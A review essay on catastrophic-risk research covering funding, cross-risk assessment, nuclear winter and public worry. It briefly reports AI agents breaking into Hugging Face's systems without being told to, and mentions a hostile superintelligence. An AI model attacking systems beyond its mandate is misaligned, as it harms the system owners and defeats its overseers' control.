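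In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues examined six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising in the next decade, mostly because of human activity. They expected the risks from asteroids and volcanoes to stay level or fall.

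Congress required expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next thirty years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, but the summary by Willis and colleagues contains no such total. Their report explains why they did not focus on probabilities. They could give figures for asteroids and supereruptions because astronomers and geologists have long records. An asteroid about three kilometres wide strikes roughly every 10 million years, and a supereruption happens about every 15,000 years, so the chance of a supereruption in the next thirty years is about 0.2%. But published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%, and for AI they found little evidence and little rigorous modelling.

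The numbers are therefore best for natural hazards, whose risk is not growing, and worst for the human-made dangers that worry most people in the field. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rank the risks by integrated assessment, as Baum and Barrett do. RAND's researchers may simply have been honest about the problem. They recommended further assessment, a federal research programme, planning where the evidence allows, and more international cooperation.

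The Act's other requirements are more practical. Officials must write a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe, even if several kinds of critical infrastructure fail for a long time. They must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adopting it, and also recommend further steps to Congress (the U.S. Code reprints these provisions in its notes). Much of this work falls to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for FEMA to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026).

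It is hard to tell how much the institutes influenced the Act. There is better evidence that they had some influence on the assessment. Willis and colleagues thank RAND's president, Jason Matheny, for his advice, and Matheny wrote one of the field's early papers on human extinction in 2007.

In Britain, FHI staff gave evidence to Parliament, worked temporarily in government departments and helped write a 2021 report on resilience to extreme risks, which a minister praised in a speech. The prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, at the United Nations. Sandberg lists these among the institute's achievements, but they are stronger evidence that politicians listened than that anything changed. In 2024 the United Nations' Pact for the Future mentioned existential risks, but Jehn and colleagues say much of it is still at the planning stage. The Bulletin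 of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* praises the American Act as a blueprint, but finds that no government is making a systematic effort to understand these risks as a whole.

### Who pays for it

Two important donors have left the field since 2014. Skoll closed his Global Threats Fund in 2017, though its pandemic work continued as a separate organisation. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced that it would stop funding that work. Nuclear specialists lost funding for reasons that had little to do with whether nuclear war had become less likely.

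Effective altruists had a second very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, until FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed in November 2022. The field then depended more heavily on Open Philanthropy. In early 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discussed the field with more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers. His impression was that AI and related problems received more than 60% of the resources that effective altruists devoted to catastrophic risk. Even people who worked on biological threats were paying a lot of attention to how AI might worsen those threats. Todd estimated that total philanthropic spending on nuclear security was perhaps 30 million dollars, with hardly any of it coming from effective altruists.

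His 60% was a rough guess and covered only effective altruists, but it is far above the quarter of publications that Jehn and colleagues found. Some of the difference is an artefact, because AI researchers often don't publish in journals. But donors also prefer AI, while university lecturers can write about other risks, such as volcanoes, without funding from Open Philanthropy.

Todd thought that a billion dollars in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. He argued that one team of grantmakers is bound to have blind spots and that people may avoid a career that depends on so few decision-makers. Another participant in the discussion was less sure, because a new foundation would have to consistently find better grants than Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy might respond by leaving the new foundation to pay for projects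 that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. That is a good reason to doubt Todd's estimate, but relying on one funder is still dangerous. If Open Philanthropy's staff lost interest in general work on catastrophic risk, many of the people who do that work would have nowhere else to apply.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER attacked their own field in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that if existential risk means the loss of humanity's potential, nobody can say what counts as such a loss without first deciding what humanity ought to become. In their view, the field's leading writers had settled this with a "techno-utopian approach", which combined longtermism with a utilitarian wish for enormous future populations and with transhumanism, the hope that people will use technology to overcome human limits. Few people hold these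 views, yet the researchers were advising governments on dangers to everybody. Cremer and Kemp also thought the approach led researchers to favour technical fixes. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic decisions about how to handle the risks. They said that some colleagues had feared the paper would cost them funding from effective altruists.

The figures from Jehn and colleagues support the complaint about membership. Kemp co-wrote that review, so it isn't independent of him, but he could hardly have influenced how many of the field's authors are men. Sandberg agrees that diversity helped FHI, and says that Oxford's insistence on conventional academic credentials stopped FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. Even if that's true, it doesn't explain why all ten of the most prolific authors are men, since most of them worked elsewhere. Jehn and colleagues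 put more of the blame on the disciplines the field recruits from.

The complaint about values is harder to judge. Baum has argued that near-term benefits alone justify most measures against catastrophe, and that only some depend on valuing the distant future. If so, someone who finds transhumanism absurd can still support most of the field's practical proposals. Values matter more when researchers decide which risks to put first. A person who cares mainly about people alive today might well move money from reducing AI risk to reducing nuclear risk.

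Defenders can also say that future generations have no vote and that democratic governments neglect rare disasters, which is why a few private institutes took up the subject. Cremer and Kemp can accept all this and still object that a small group with similar opinions is badly placed to notice its own mistakes. The field may be getting less narrow, since research on food security grew quickly after 2015 and more of the field's researchers now borrow methods from the study of ordinary disasters. However, its funding has become more concentrated over the same period.

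### A community, a field or a set of institutes?

Research on catastrophic risks in general is a field, although a small one. It has its own literature, a few employers, some conferences and a funder. It also outlasted FHI, its best-known institute and oldest university centre, because former staff took the same questions elsewhere. Losing FHI would have done more damage if the field had been only a set of institutes.

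There is also a cross-risk community, but it is much smaller than the number of publications suggests. In most of the clusters Jehn and colleagues found, authors raise catastrophic risk as a discussion point and then return to their main subject. An epidemiologist who mentions human extinction in one paper, for example, is not part of the community. The people who do identify with the subject work mostly at a handful of organisations, and many are also effective altruists.

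Nuclear specialists are the group most obviously missing from the field. They have decades of experience with governments, and they have needed money since the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear work, but effective altruists have given them almost none.

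## Do the risks share enough causes and remedies to be worked on together?

There are four reasons to think nuclear specialists should work with people who study pandemics, volcanoes or AI. Several catastrophes may have the same cause, one may make another more likely or more deadly, and some measures may protect against many of them at once. Even if the risks were entirely separate, a donor or a government would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

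### Two independent risks

Separate dangers are the easiest to calculate. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one catastrophe and a 20% chance of another, and neither affects the other. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Halving the first risk raises this to 76%, a gain of 4 points, and halving the second raises it to 81%, a gain of 9. Halving both gives 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, a gain of 13.5 points, which is barely more than the two separate gains added together. The extra half a point is the product of the two reductions:

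$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

If two risks are independent and each is unlikely, the chance that both occur is very small, so two teams working separately could achieve almost all the benefit of reducing both. Independent risks therefore give little reason for joint work, except to decide how to divide the money.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to make that decision. In their model, humanity has a baseline chance $s_i$ of surviving risk $i$. Spending $v_i$ on the risk raises this chance by $a_iv_i$, where $a_i$ measures how well the risk responds to money. The aim is to make the chance of surviving everything as high as possible:

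$$\prod_i (s_i + a_i v_i)$$

The next dollar does the most good where the ratio $(s_i + a_iv_i)/a_i$ is lowest. A planner should therefore fund the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio rises to match the next lowest, then fund both, and so on until the money runs out. A risk can deserve priority because it is cheap to reduce or because humanity is unlikely to survive it. In one of the paper's examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because it brings the overall chance of survival to 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

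The effect is much weaker when the risks are smaller. With risks of 10% and 20%, if the same money could cut either by five percentage points, spending it on the larger one would raise the overall chance of survival by 4.5 points instead of 4. Elga agreed in an online discussion that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

Elga and his colleagues also tested whether people divide money well. They gave 2,072 Americans an imaginary $100 million to divide among three risks, and told them the odds and the effect of spending for each. People spread the money too evenly. On a scale where a perfectly even split scores about 1.10, participants in the first experiment averaged 1.03, while the best answers averaged 0.83. Participants noticed which risks responded well to money but gave too little to those with a low chance of survival. The researchers told another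 group how many times greater the chance of surviving each risk would be if it received the whole budget, but this didn't help.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk that would remain. Drawing up these budgets requires figures for every risk, which is a reason to have some researchers study all of them. But the study's participants were members of the public, the risks were unnamed, and each dollar spent was as effective as the one before. Officials who know the subject might do better, though they would have much worse figures.

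### Integrated assessment

Baum and Barrett's formula compares one action with another. In their wider method, called integrated assessment, analysts estimate the risks and each action's cost and effect, then look for the set of actions that most reduces the total probability of catastrophe within a given budget. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a traveller who can pack either one large valuable object or several smaller ones.

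For example, suppose a government could lower the probability of catastrophe by 5 in 10,000 by spending 100 million dollars on arms control. It could instead spend 60 million on vaccine factories, for a reduction of 3 in 10,000, and 40 million on grain stores. The stores would lower the probability of catastrophic famine by 1 in 10,000 for each of three causes: nuclear war, a volcanic eruption and abrupt climate change. The factories and stores together are the better choice, with a reduction of about 6 in 10,000. A nuclear specialist who counted only famine after a nuclear war would put their combined reduction at about 4 in 10,000 and choose arms control.

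Baum and Barrett refined their method because analysing each risk with its own list of remedies would miss measures that help against several risks and measures that reduce one risk but increase another. They recommend assessing whole systems of risk and whole packages of actions. They also want analysts to consult the people who would have to act. If a government cannot take a step, the analysts should drop it, and if the government is merely reluctant, they should add the cost of persuading it.

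The estimates are the weak point, as they were in RAND's assessment. Asteroids are probably the best understood of these dangers, yet a 2016 analysis found that most of the risk of a cataclysmic impact came from objects between 300 metres and a kilometre across, whereas earlier studies had found that only larger ones could cause a cataclysm. The 2016 analysis defined a cataclysm by the energy released, and nobody knows how many people such an impact would kill or whether civilisation would recover. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of catastrophes the largest uncertainty in the subject. For nuclear war, even the likelihood is hard to estimate. Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded Baum's remark that his detailed estimates of the yearly chance of war between the United States and Russia ranged over several orders of magnitude.

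Risk estimates also change for different reasons. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that since his book came out in 2020, the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk of nuclear war had risen. Part of the fall in climate risk came from cuts in emissions compared with business as usual. The rest came from evidence that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than people had feared, so, as Ord points out, this part of the risk had always been lower than they thought. Anyone who moves money between causes needs to keep up with such discoveries in several sciences.

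Measures that help against many risks partly avoid the problem. If grain stores would save lives after both a nuclear war and an eruption, a government has less need to know which is more likely. But it still needs estimates of how likely they are to decide whether grain stores are better than arms control.

### Common causes

Baum and Barrett sort the risks into four categories, and there is a strong case that the risks within some of them share causes. Energy and farming drive much of climate change, species loss and freshwater depletion, so clean energy and diets with less meat reduce several environmental risks at once. Better relations between states lower the chance of both nuclear and biological war. Emerging technologies such as AI and biotechnology have less in common, since a safe design for one doesn't help with the other, and natural disasters have no common cause.

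In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) looked for a cause that these categories share. He imagined that engineers had learned to make very powerful AI systems pursue whatever goals they were given, and that governments left markets almost unregulated. The firms that retained the most earnings would then grow fastest. To keep up, firms run by machines would push down wages and payments to shareholders, and would use natural resources without regard for the damage. Even the owners of capital would suffer in the end. He proposed degrowth, a smaller economy with more sharing and redistribution, as the answer to both environmental damage and dangerous AI.

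Pueyo presents this as a thought experiment, and it depends heavily on the assumption that nothing restrains the firms. It also leaves out too much to be a general explanation. The Soviet Union built the world's largest nuclear arsenal and polluted on a vast scale without capitalist markets.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, 2025) offers a looser account of the shared causes that covers more cases. Seventy-eight corporate and state producers of fossil fuels account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide people have emitted. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead the development of AI. Each of these companies and states has something to gain from its activity, while everybody bears the risk, and governments have not changed those incentives.

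This is a fair description, but problems of the same form can need very different solutions. A carbon tax makes coal less profitable, but it does not reduce military leaders' fear of a surprise attack. The closest thing to a common legal remedy in this literature is Grant Wilson's 2013 proposal for a single treaty on dangerous new technologies. The treaty would set rules for laboratory safety, precaution, scientific publication and public consultation. These rules could help people who regulate biotechnology and AI, but they would not cover missiles or emissions.

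### Risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Ord introduced another way to count risk, by existential risk factor. A risk factor is a situation or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it would not be an existential catastrophe itself. Ord borrowed the method from public health, where researchers can divide ill health by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks, but can also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Similarly, a risk factor's contribution is the total risk now minus the total if the factor were absent.

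His main example is war between great powers. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a war. If it doesn't happen, the chances of two catastrophes are 5% and 10%. If it does, they rise to 30% and 60%. On average the risks are 10% and 20%, as in the earlier example, but now they tend to occur together:

$$0.8 \times (0.95 \times 0.90) + 0.2 \times (0.70 \times 0.40) = 0.74$$

The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 74%. If diplomats could rule out the war, it would rise to 85.5%, a gain of 11.5 points. Halving the larger risk directly would add only 8 points. A specialist in either catastrophe could easily overlook the greater benefit of preventing the war, because people don't usually think of that as pandemic policy.

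Ord guessed that removing the danger of great-power war might eliminate as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century. He put the total at about one in six, so a tenth of it is more than one and a half percentage points. According to *Risky Business*, by the American nuclear security organisation NTI, he put the chance that nuclear war and the famine after it would end humanity in the next century at 1 in 1,000. War would then add more than ten times as much risk indirectly as directly. If he is even roughly right, people who work only on AI or viruses to prevent extinction have good reason to care about relations between America and China.

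His figures are guesses, though, and nobody has measured how much a war would speed up dangerous research. Nobody can pay to rule out great-power war for a century, either. It would be more useful to know how much a particular treaty or hotline lowers the chance of war, and specialists in international security are best able to judge that.

Climate change may be a risk factor too. The EA Forum's entry on *Compound existential risk* describes a warming world in which international tension sets off a race to build AI. That is possible, but each extra step makes such a story less likely, and a writer can connect almost any two dangers this way. In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues set out to study these indirect effects systematically. They begin by admitting that nobody can verify the common claim that climate change is an imminent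 threat to humanity.

### Loss of sunlight

The best-supported link across the risks is that nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact could all darken the sky. Smoke from burning cities, or particles from an eruption or impact, could rise high enough to spread around the world. Less sunlight would then reach the ground, temperatures would fall and harvests would fail in countries far from the disaster.

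A nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could each cause famine by blocking sunlight. A mild case followed the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, when the next summer was so cold that crops failed in Europe and New England. For nuclear war, the evidence comes from models. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die, mostly of hunger, after a war between the United States and Russia. Other scientists dispute the estimate's assumptions about how much of each city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Nuclear specialists, volcanologists and asteroid researchers all need to know how crops respond to cold and dim light, but none of them is trained to find out.

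Research on this link has affected politics. Baum and Barrett cite Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that studies of nuclear winter influenced him to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. It must have helped that Carl Sagan, then one of the most famous scientists in America, had publicised the idea.

The remedies overlap as well. Governments can store food and prepare to produce it in ways that need less sunlight. David Denkenberger and others have studied such methods for over a decade, and Jehn's work on seaweed is part of the same effort. A nuclear winter could last for years, and storing enough food for the whole world would be very expensive, so new sources would have to replace the stores before they ran out. Countries could also agree to keep trade open. During past shortages, governments have often banned food exports to protect their own people, which usually drove world prices higher.

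It is less clear how well one plan would work for all three disasters. A distant eruption would leave most countries with working ports, factories and fuel supplies, which they could use to build seaweed farms. A nuclear war might destroy these and leave the survivors unwilling to trade. The crop calculations would apply in every case, but a plan that relied on world trade might fail after a war even if it might work after an eruption. The evidence that people could produce enough food is also much stronger than the evidence that they would get it to those who needed it. Nobody has tried most of these methods at close to the necessary scale.

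Some people object that preparing for a catastrophe makes one more likely, because a government with shelters and full granaries may be readier to go to war. Ord thinks this is rarely a good reason to stay unprepared. People who feel safer may take more risks, but the added risk normally cancels only part of the benefit of preparing.

### AI and weapons

The link between the risks with the most recent evidence is AI's effect on the others. Biologists and AI safety researchers have had to work together because a model that answers questions about viruses could help someone make one. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and don't show that anyone had obtained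 such weapons with the model's help. But judging the biological danger requires both access to the model and knowledge of how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen, so AI companies and biologists need each other's help.

The link between AI and nuclear war rests mostly on argument. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggests that AI could raise other risks without becoming much more capable than it was then. States that believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less on everything else, neglect safety, buy autonomous weapons and become more likely to fight. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and sets aside AI's possible benefits. In July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into computer systems that nobody told them to attack. This makes it more plausible that AI could interfere with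 power grids or military networks, but a website is a much easier target than a missile launch system.

AI may also lower other risks, which creates a difficult trade-off. Baum and Barrett consider a group deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence that may kill everyone if it is unsafe, but may help to prevent pandemics and wars if it is safe. The decision depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without the superintelligence. Someone who believes civilisation is likely to destroy itself soon will accept a riskier one than someone who thinks there is time to wait, so nobody can make this decision well by studying AI alone. People who want to build the superintelligence also have a reason to exaggerate the other dangers.

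### Double catastrophes

One disaster could turn a safety measure into a second disaster. In 2013 Baum and two colleagues described how this could happen with geoengineering. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the flights, most of the warming the particles had prevented would arrive within a decade or so, while the survivors were still trying to recover. Farmers would have far less time to adapt than if the warming came gradually.

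Arnscheidt uses the term latent risk for a danger that people create now but that becomes active only if the world changes in a certain way. Geoengineering, with flights that release particles to cool the planet, would be a clear example. A climate specialist might judge the flights safe because states would have every reason to continue them, and a pandemic specialist might never consider them. Nobody has cooled the planet this way, so the evidence comes from climate models and from what is known about how long such particles stay in the air, and no society has tried to restart the flights.

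The risk of a sudden stop matters most before a cooling programme begins, when its designers could still require several countries to keep spare aircraft, or limit the cooling so that a stop would do less harm. They would need to ask people who study other catastrophes what might interrupt the flights, but this would take a few meetings and a report, and it is hard to see why it would need a movement.

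### Would specialists do better alone?

The most important measures against catastrophe mostly address one danger each. Nuclear weapons require treaties and reliable warning systems, pandemics require vaccines, climate change requires cuts in emissions, and AI requires rules about what companies may build. A person may need ten years to become good at any of these. Baum and Barrett want to study the risks together, but they accept that each kind of natural disaster generally needs its own means of prevention and that the details of safe design differ between technologies. Even hardening an electricity grid helps mainly against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

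In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue the opposite but supply further evidence for specialists. They compare better collective decision-making to a tightrope walker's balancing pole, which helps more than trying to guard against every possible gust of wind. Experiments have found that small groups that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others, and that how members interact matters more than how clever they are. A prediction market, in which people bet on future events, also forecast rates of epidemic disease better than a simple projection of past trends did.

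These results are encouraging, but they come from strangers solving puzzles and may not apply to a cabinet during a nuclear crisis. Yang and Sandberg also emphasise that small groups with a special commitment to one subject help people notice new dangers. Scientists who studied the ozone layer did this in the past, and Yang and Sandberg name asteroid researchers and the AI safety community as present examples. A general community could make new dangers harder to notice if it drew people away from such groups.

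The best reply to the specialists is that they tend to study what starts a catastrophe and neglect what makes it spread. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, who study systemic risk, note that researchers usually treat AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately even though shocks can pass from one part of society to another. Arnscheidt distinguishes a hazard, such as a virus, from the vulnerability of the society it strikes. The same virus does more harm where hospitals are already full and medicines come from a single factory abroad. When the container ship *Ever Given* accidentally blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, it delayed billions of dollars' worth of trade.

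Close connections between countries also help a region with a failed harvest buy food elsewhere. Arnscheidt repeats a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade can protect people from small disasters and expose them to large ones. This doesn't establish that the world is more vulnerable overall than it was fifty years ago, and Arnscheidt claims only that there are signs that it is.

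Some writers go further and say that separating the risks is a mistake. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises Ord's *The Precipice* for adding up dangers as if they were nearly independent, and a Cambridge fellowship for sorting its fellows by hazard. The first criticism is a little unfair, because Ord's risk factors were meant to correct this. In 2026 Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape wrote in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's report, that environmental, technological and security risks increasingly reinforce one another. They may be right, but they were summing up for a foundation that promotes global governance, and the claim needs evidence about particular links between risks.

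Research on vulnerability points to remedies that specialists would probably undervalue. Baum and Barrett describe two ways to make society more resilient. One is to keep civilisation working through a disaster by building spare capacity into supply chains and protecting the ports and transformers that other systems depend on. The other is to help survivors manage locally if civilisation fails. These measures would help in most of the catastrophes they list.

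Common remedies such as grain stores would not help against a disaster that killed everyone at once, and Baum and Barrett give a hostile superintelligence as one example. The value of these remedies therefore depends on which catastrophes a person most wants to prevent. Someone worried about the collapse of civilisation can find plenty of useful work that applies to several risks. Many people in AI safety, however, are convinced that the main danger is extinction by AI. Grain stores would do little to address that, so these people may reasonably spend their whole careers on AI.

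Most of the useful cooperation is between particular specialists. A volcanologist and a nuclear analyst can plan food supplies together without agreeing about AI, and a virologist can test a language model without studying asteroids. A few people need to look at all the risks to notice such pairings and compare where money would do the most good.

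## How does the public respond to warnings about one catastrophe or many?

Unlike cooperation among specialists, a public movement against catastrophic risks in general would depend on how people react to hearing about several dangers at once. If people who start to worry about engineered viruses stop worrying about nuclear war, the movement's new warnings would undo the effect of its earlier ones. It would also need general warnings that persuade people about as well as specific ones. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether one worry displaces another, but have rarely compared general warnings with specific ones.

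### Is there a finite pool of worry?

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested that people have limited emotional resources for absorbing bad events, and that these resources take time to recover. Elke Weber, who studies how people judge risks, later applied the idea to environmental threats as the finite pool of worry hypothesis. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Weber argued that people take precautions only when a danger alarms them. In the abstract, she therefore advised care in raising concern about global warming, because people might become less concerned about other important dangers.

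Grist (2010) describes an early example in which farmers in Argentina rated their worry about politics, the weather and the economy, and then saw a forecast of too little rain the next spring. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about political instability, although the political situation had not changed. Grist also reported that Google searches for global warming fell when unemployment rose. That is weaker evidence, because people can stop looking up a subject without worrying less about it.

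Even a real fall in concern can have more than one explanation. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* distinguishes emotional exhaustion from deliberate ranking, in which a person facing a deadly virus decides that air pollution is less urgent. It also describes the opposite possibility, affect generalisation, in which fear of one thing makes people more anxious about others. A rise in concern about pollution during a pandemic would count against both exhaustion and ranking.

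### Climate concern during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually good test, because a new threat reached almost everybody within a few weeks. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) draws on a survey of 2,777 people in Britain about climate change in April 2019, and a second survey of 1,858 of the same people in June 2020, after three months of lockdown.

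People's ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of the four measures. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When the researchers asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. When the question was about the United Kingdom alone, almost equal numbers chose each.

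Evensen and colleagues examined almost 124 million tweets from Britain and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, too few to have more than halved the climate share just by adding to the number of tweets. People who used to tweet about the climate were apparently writing about something else, even though the public's view of how serious climate change was had hardly changed.

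The survey can't completely isolate the pandemic's effect. School strikes, Extinction Rebellion's protests and the Australian wildfires also happened between the two rounds, and they may have raised concern while the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because people who had heard about these events had not changed their minds any more than people who hadn't. But they asked how serious people thought climate change was, and a person can think it very serious without worrying about it.

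Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about their worries and measured attention separately. The team's early poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. According to the poster, people whose worry about the virus increased also tended to become more worried about the climate. These findings are some of the best evidence against Weber's hypothesis, and she co-wrote the study.

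These are correlations, and a bad month at home could make someone more worried about everything. The published paper is also more cautious than the poster, which claimed that "worry begets worry". *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites some conflicting evidence that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed.

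Attention is clearly limited, but worry probably isn't limited in the same way, at least for a danger as familiar as climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many British people's pool of worry. Few people have had years to form a settled opinion about volcanic winters or engineered viruses, so concern about those might be easier to displace.

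Sisco's early results on news coverage may be more useful to campaigners. When newspapers wrote more about COVID-19, they wrote less about climate change and terrorism but more about unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was visibly damaging. One crisis can evidently bring attention to another if people see a connection between them. After a volcanic eruption, a general organisation could probably get journalists to write about food reserves, but would find it harder to interest them in AI.

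### Do warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

The same dispute exists within AI policy. Some critics of the 2023 statement on extinction said that talk of extinction drew attention away from biased systems, misinformation and lost jobs, and suited technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. All three ran in the United States between February and June 2024, and the second also ran in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

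The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third. Participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

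One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened, rating them 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 is hard to believe. Hoes and Gilardi are right that the evidence for distraction is inconsistent, though their article's title slightly overstates the case.

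Their experiments also don't test the more plausible kind of distraction, in which problems compete for limited space, time and money. Participants read five headlines in one sitting and had no reason to choose between problems. But newspaper editors have limited space on the front page, donors have limited money, and a parliamentary committee that spends its spring on extinction has less time for facial recognition. People could worry about both problems equally while the institutions that serve them neglected one.

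### Choosing a general name

A general movement also needs a name for its subject. In 2022 William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, summarised message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to that movement. Of the names tested for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, well ahead of "existential risk".

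Two of the three most successful messages were general warnings. One was that the COVID-19 pandemic was a reason to prepare for other threats to humanity too. The other was that any one threat might be unlikely in a given year, but people's children or grandchildren had an uncomfortably high chance of living through one.

The second message uses a real advantage of treating the risks together. Suppose there are ten independent threats, each with a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. Over sixty years, the chance of at least one particular threat occurring is about 6%, while the chance that at least one of the ten occurs is

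$$1 - 0.999^{10 \times 60} \approx 45\%$$

A campaigner against all ten can honestly give a much more alarming number than a campaigner against any one of them.

However, these results mainly help with choosing between general names, and don't show that "global catastrophic risk" would move people more than "nuclear war" or "the next pandemic". MacAskill's summary gave no sample sizes or scores, and he was not neutral, since he was defending his preference for promoting longtermism rather than existential risk. Both general warnings also mentioned something that affected people personally, either a pandemic they were living through or their own descendants, and this may have attracted them more than the breadth of the warning did. To find out, researchers would have to keep the mention of descendants and vary only the number of dangers.

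There is some reason to think the public would accept a general category. *Credible Threat* compared people's perceptions of coronavirus and climate change and found that they saw the two as similar in many ways. For both dangers, people who felt more threatened were more willing to have the government pay for research to reduce the risk. But both dangers were already well known, and people may find it easier to accept that two familiar dangers have something in common than to care about an unfamiliar one only because it belongs to the same category.

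### Opinion about AI since ChatGPT

Rethink Priorities also asked people how much the government should prepare for each of about ten threats, and AI came last. MacAskill thought he could learn little from this. The survey was also done before ChatGPT, and AI has since become part of many people's daily lives. *The guarded engagement loop* reports that recent US surveys find many people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and that most want more control over how it is used in their own lives.

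AI was still a low priority for most people in 2025. In June, the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when pollsters asked directly about losing control of AI, around 60% said they were concerned, about the same as in 2023.

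These answers are compatible, because people can call something worrying without having to rank it against their other concerns. The ranking is more relevant to elections, where voters weigh a candidate's position on AI against everything else they care about. It may be out of date, though, since Seismic's survey took place a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Would talk of extinction build a movement?

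Trippenbach and colleagues argue that direct warnings of extinction will not produce the civil society movement that AI regulation needs. They say people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast a technology can advance when it grows exponentially, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They therefore recommend that campaigners build support around concerns about jobs, children and relationships first, then use it to win rules that also guard against catastrophe.

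Psychologists have found evidence for each of these tendencies, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit that no experiment has directly shown that they affect how people react to AI. The theory about death also has trouble explaining the Nuclear Freeze rally of 1982, where a vast crowd protested against weapons that could have killed them all. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people then still remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That may be part of the explanation, but many of the marchers must have been too young to remember the war. Their reply also implies that people will listen to warnings of mass death when they can picture it.

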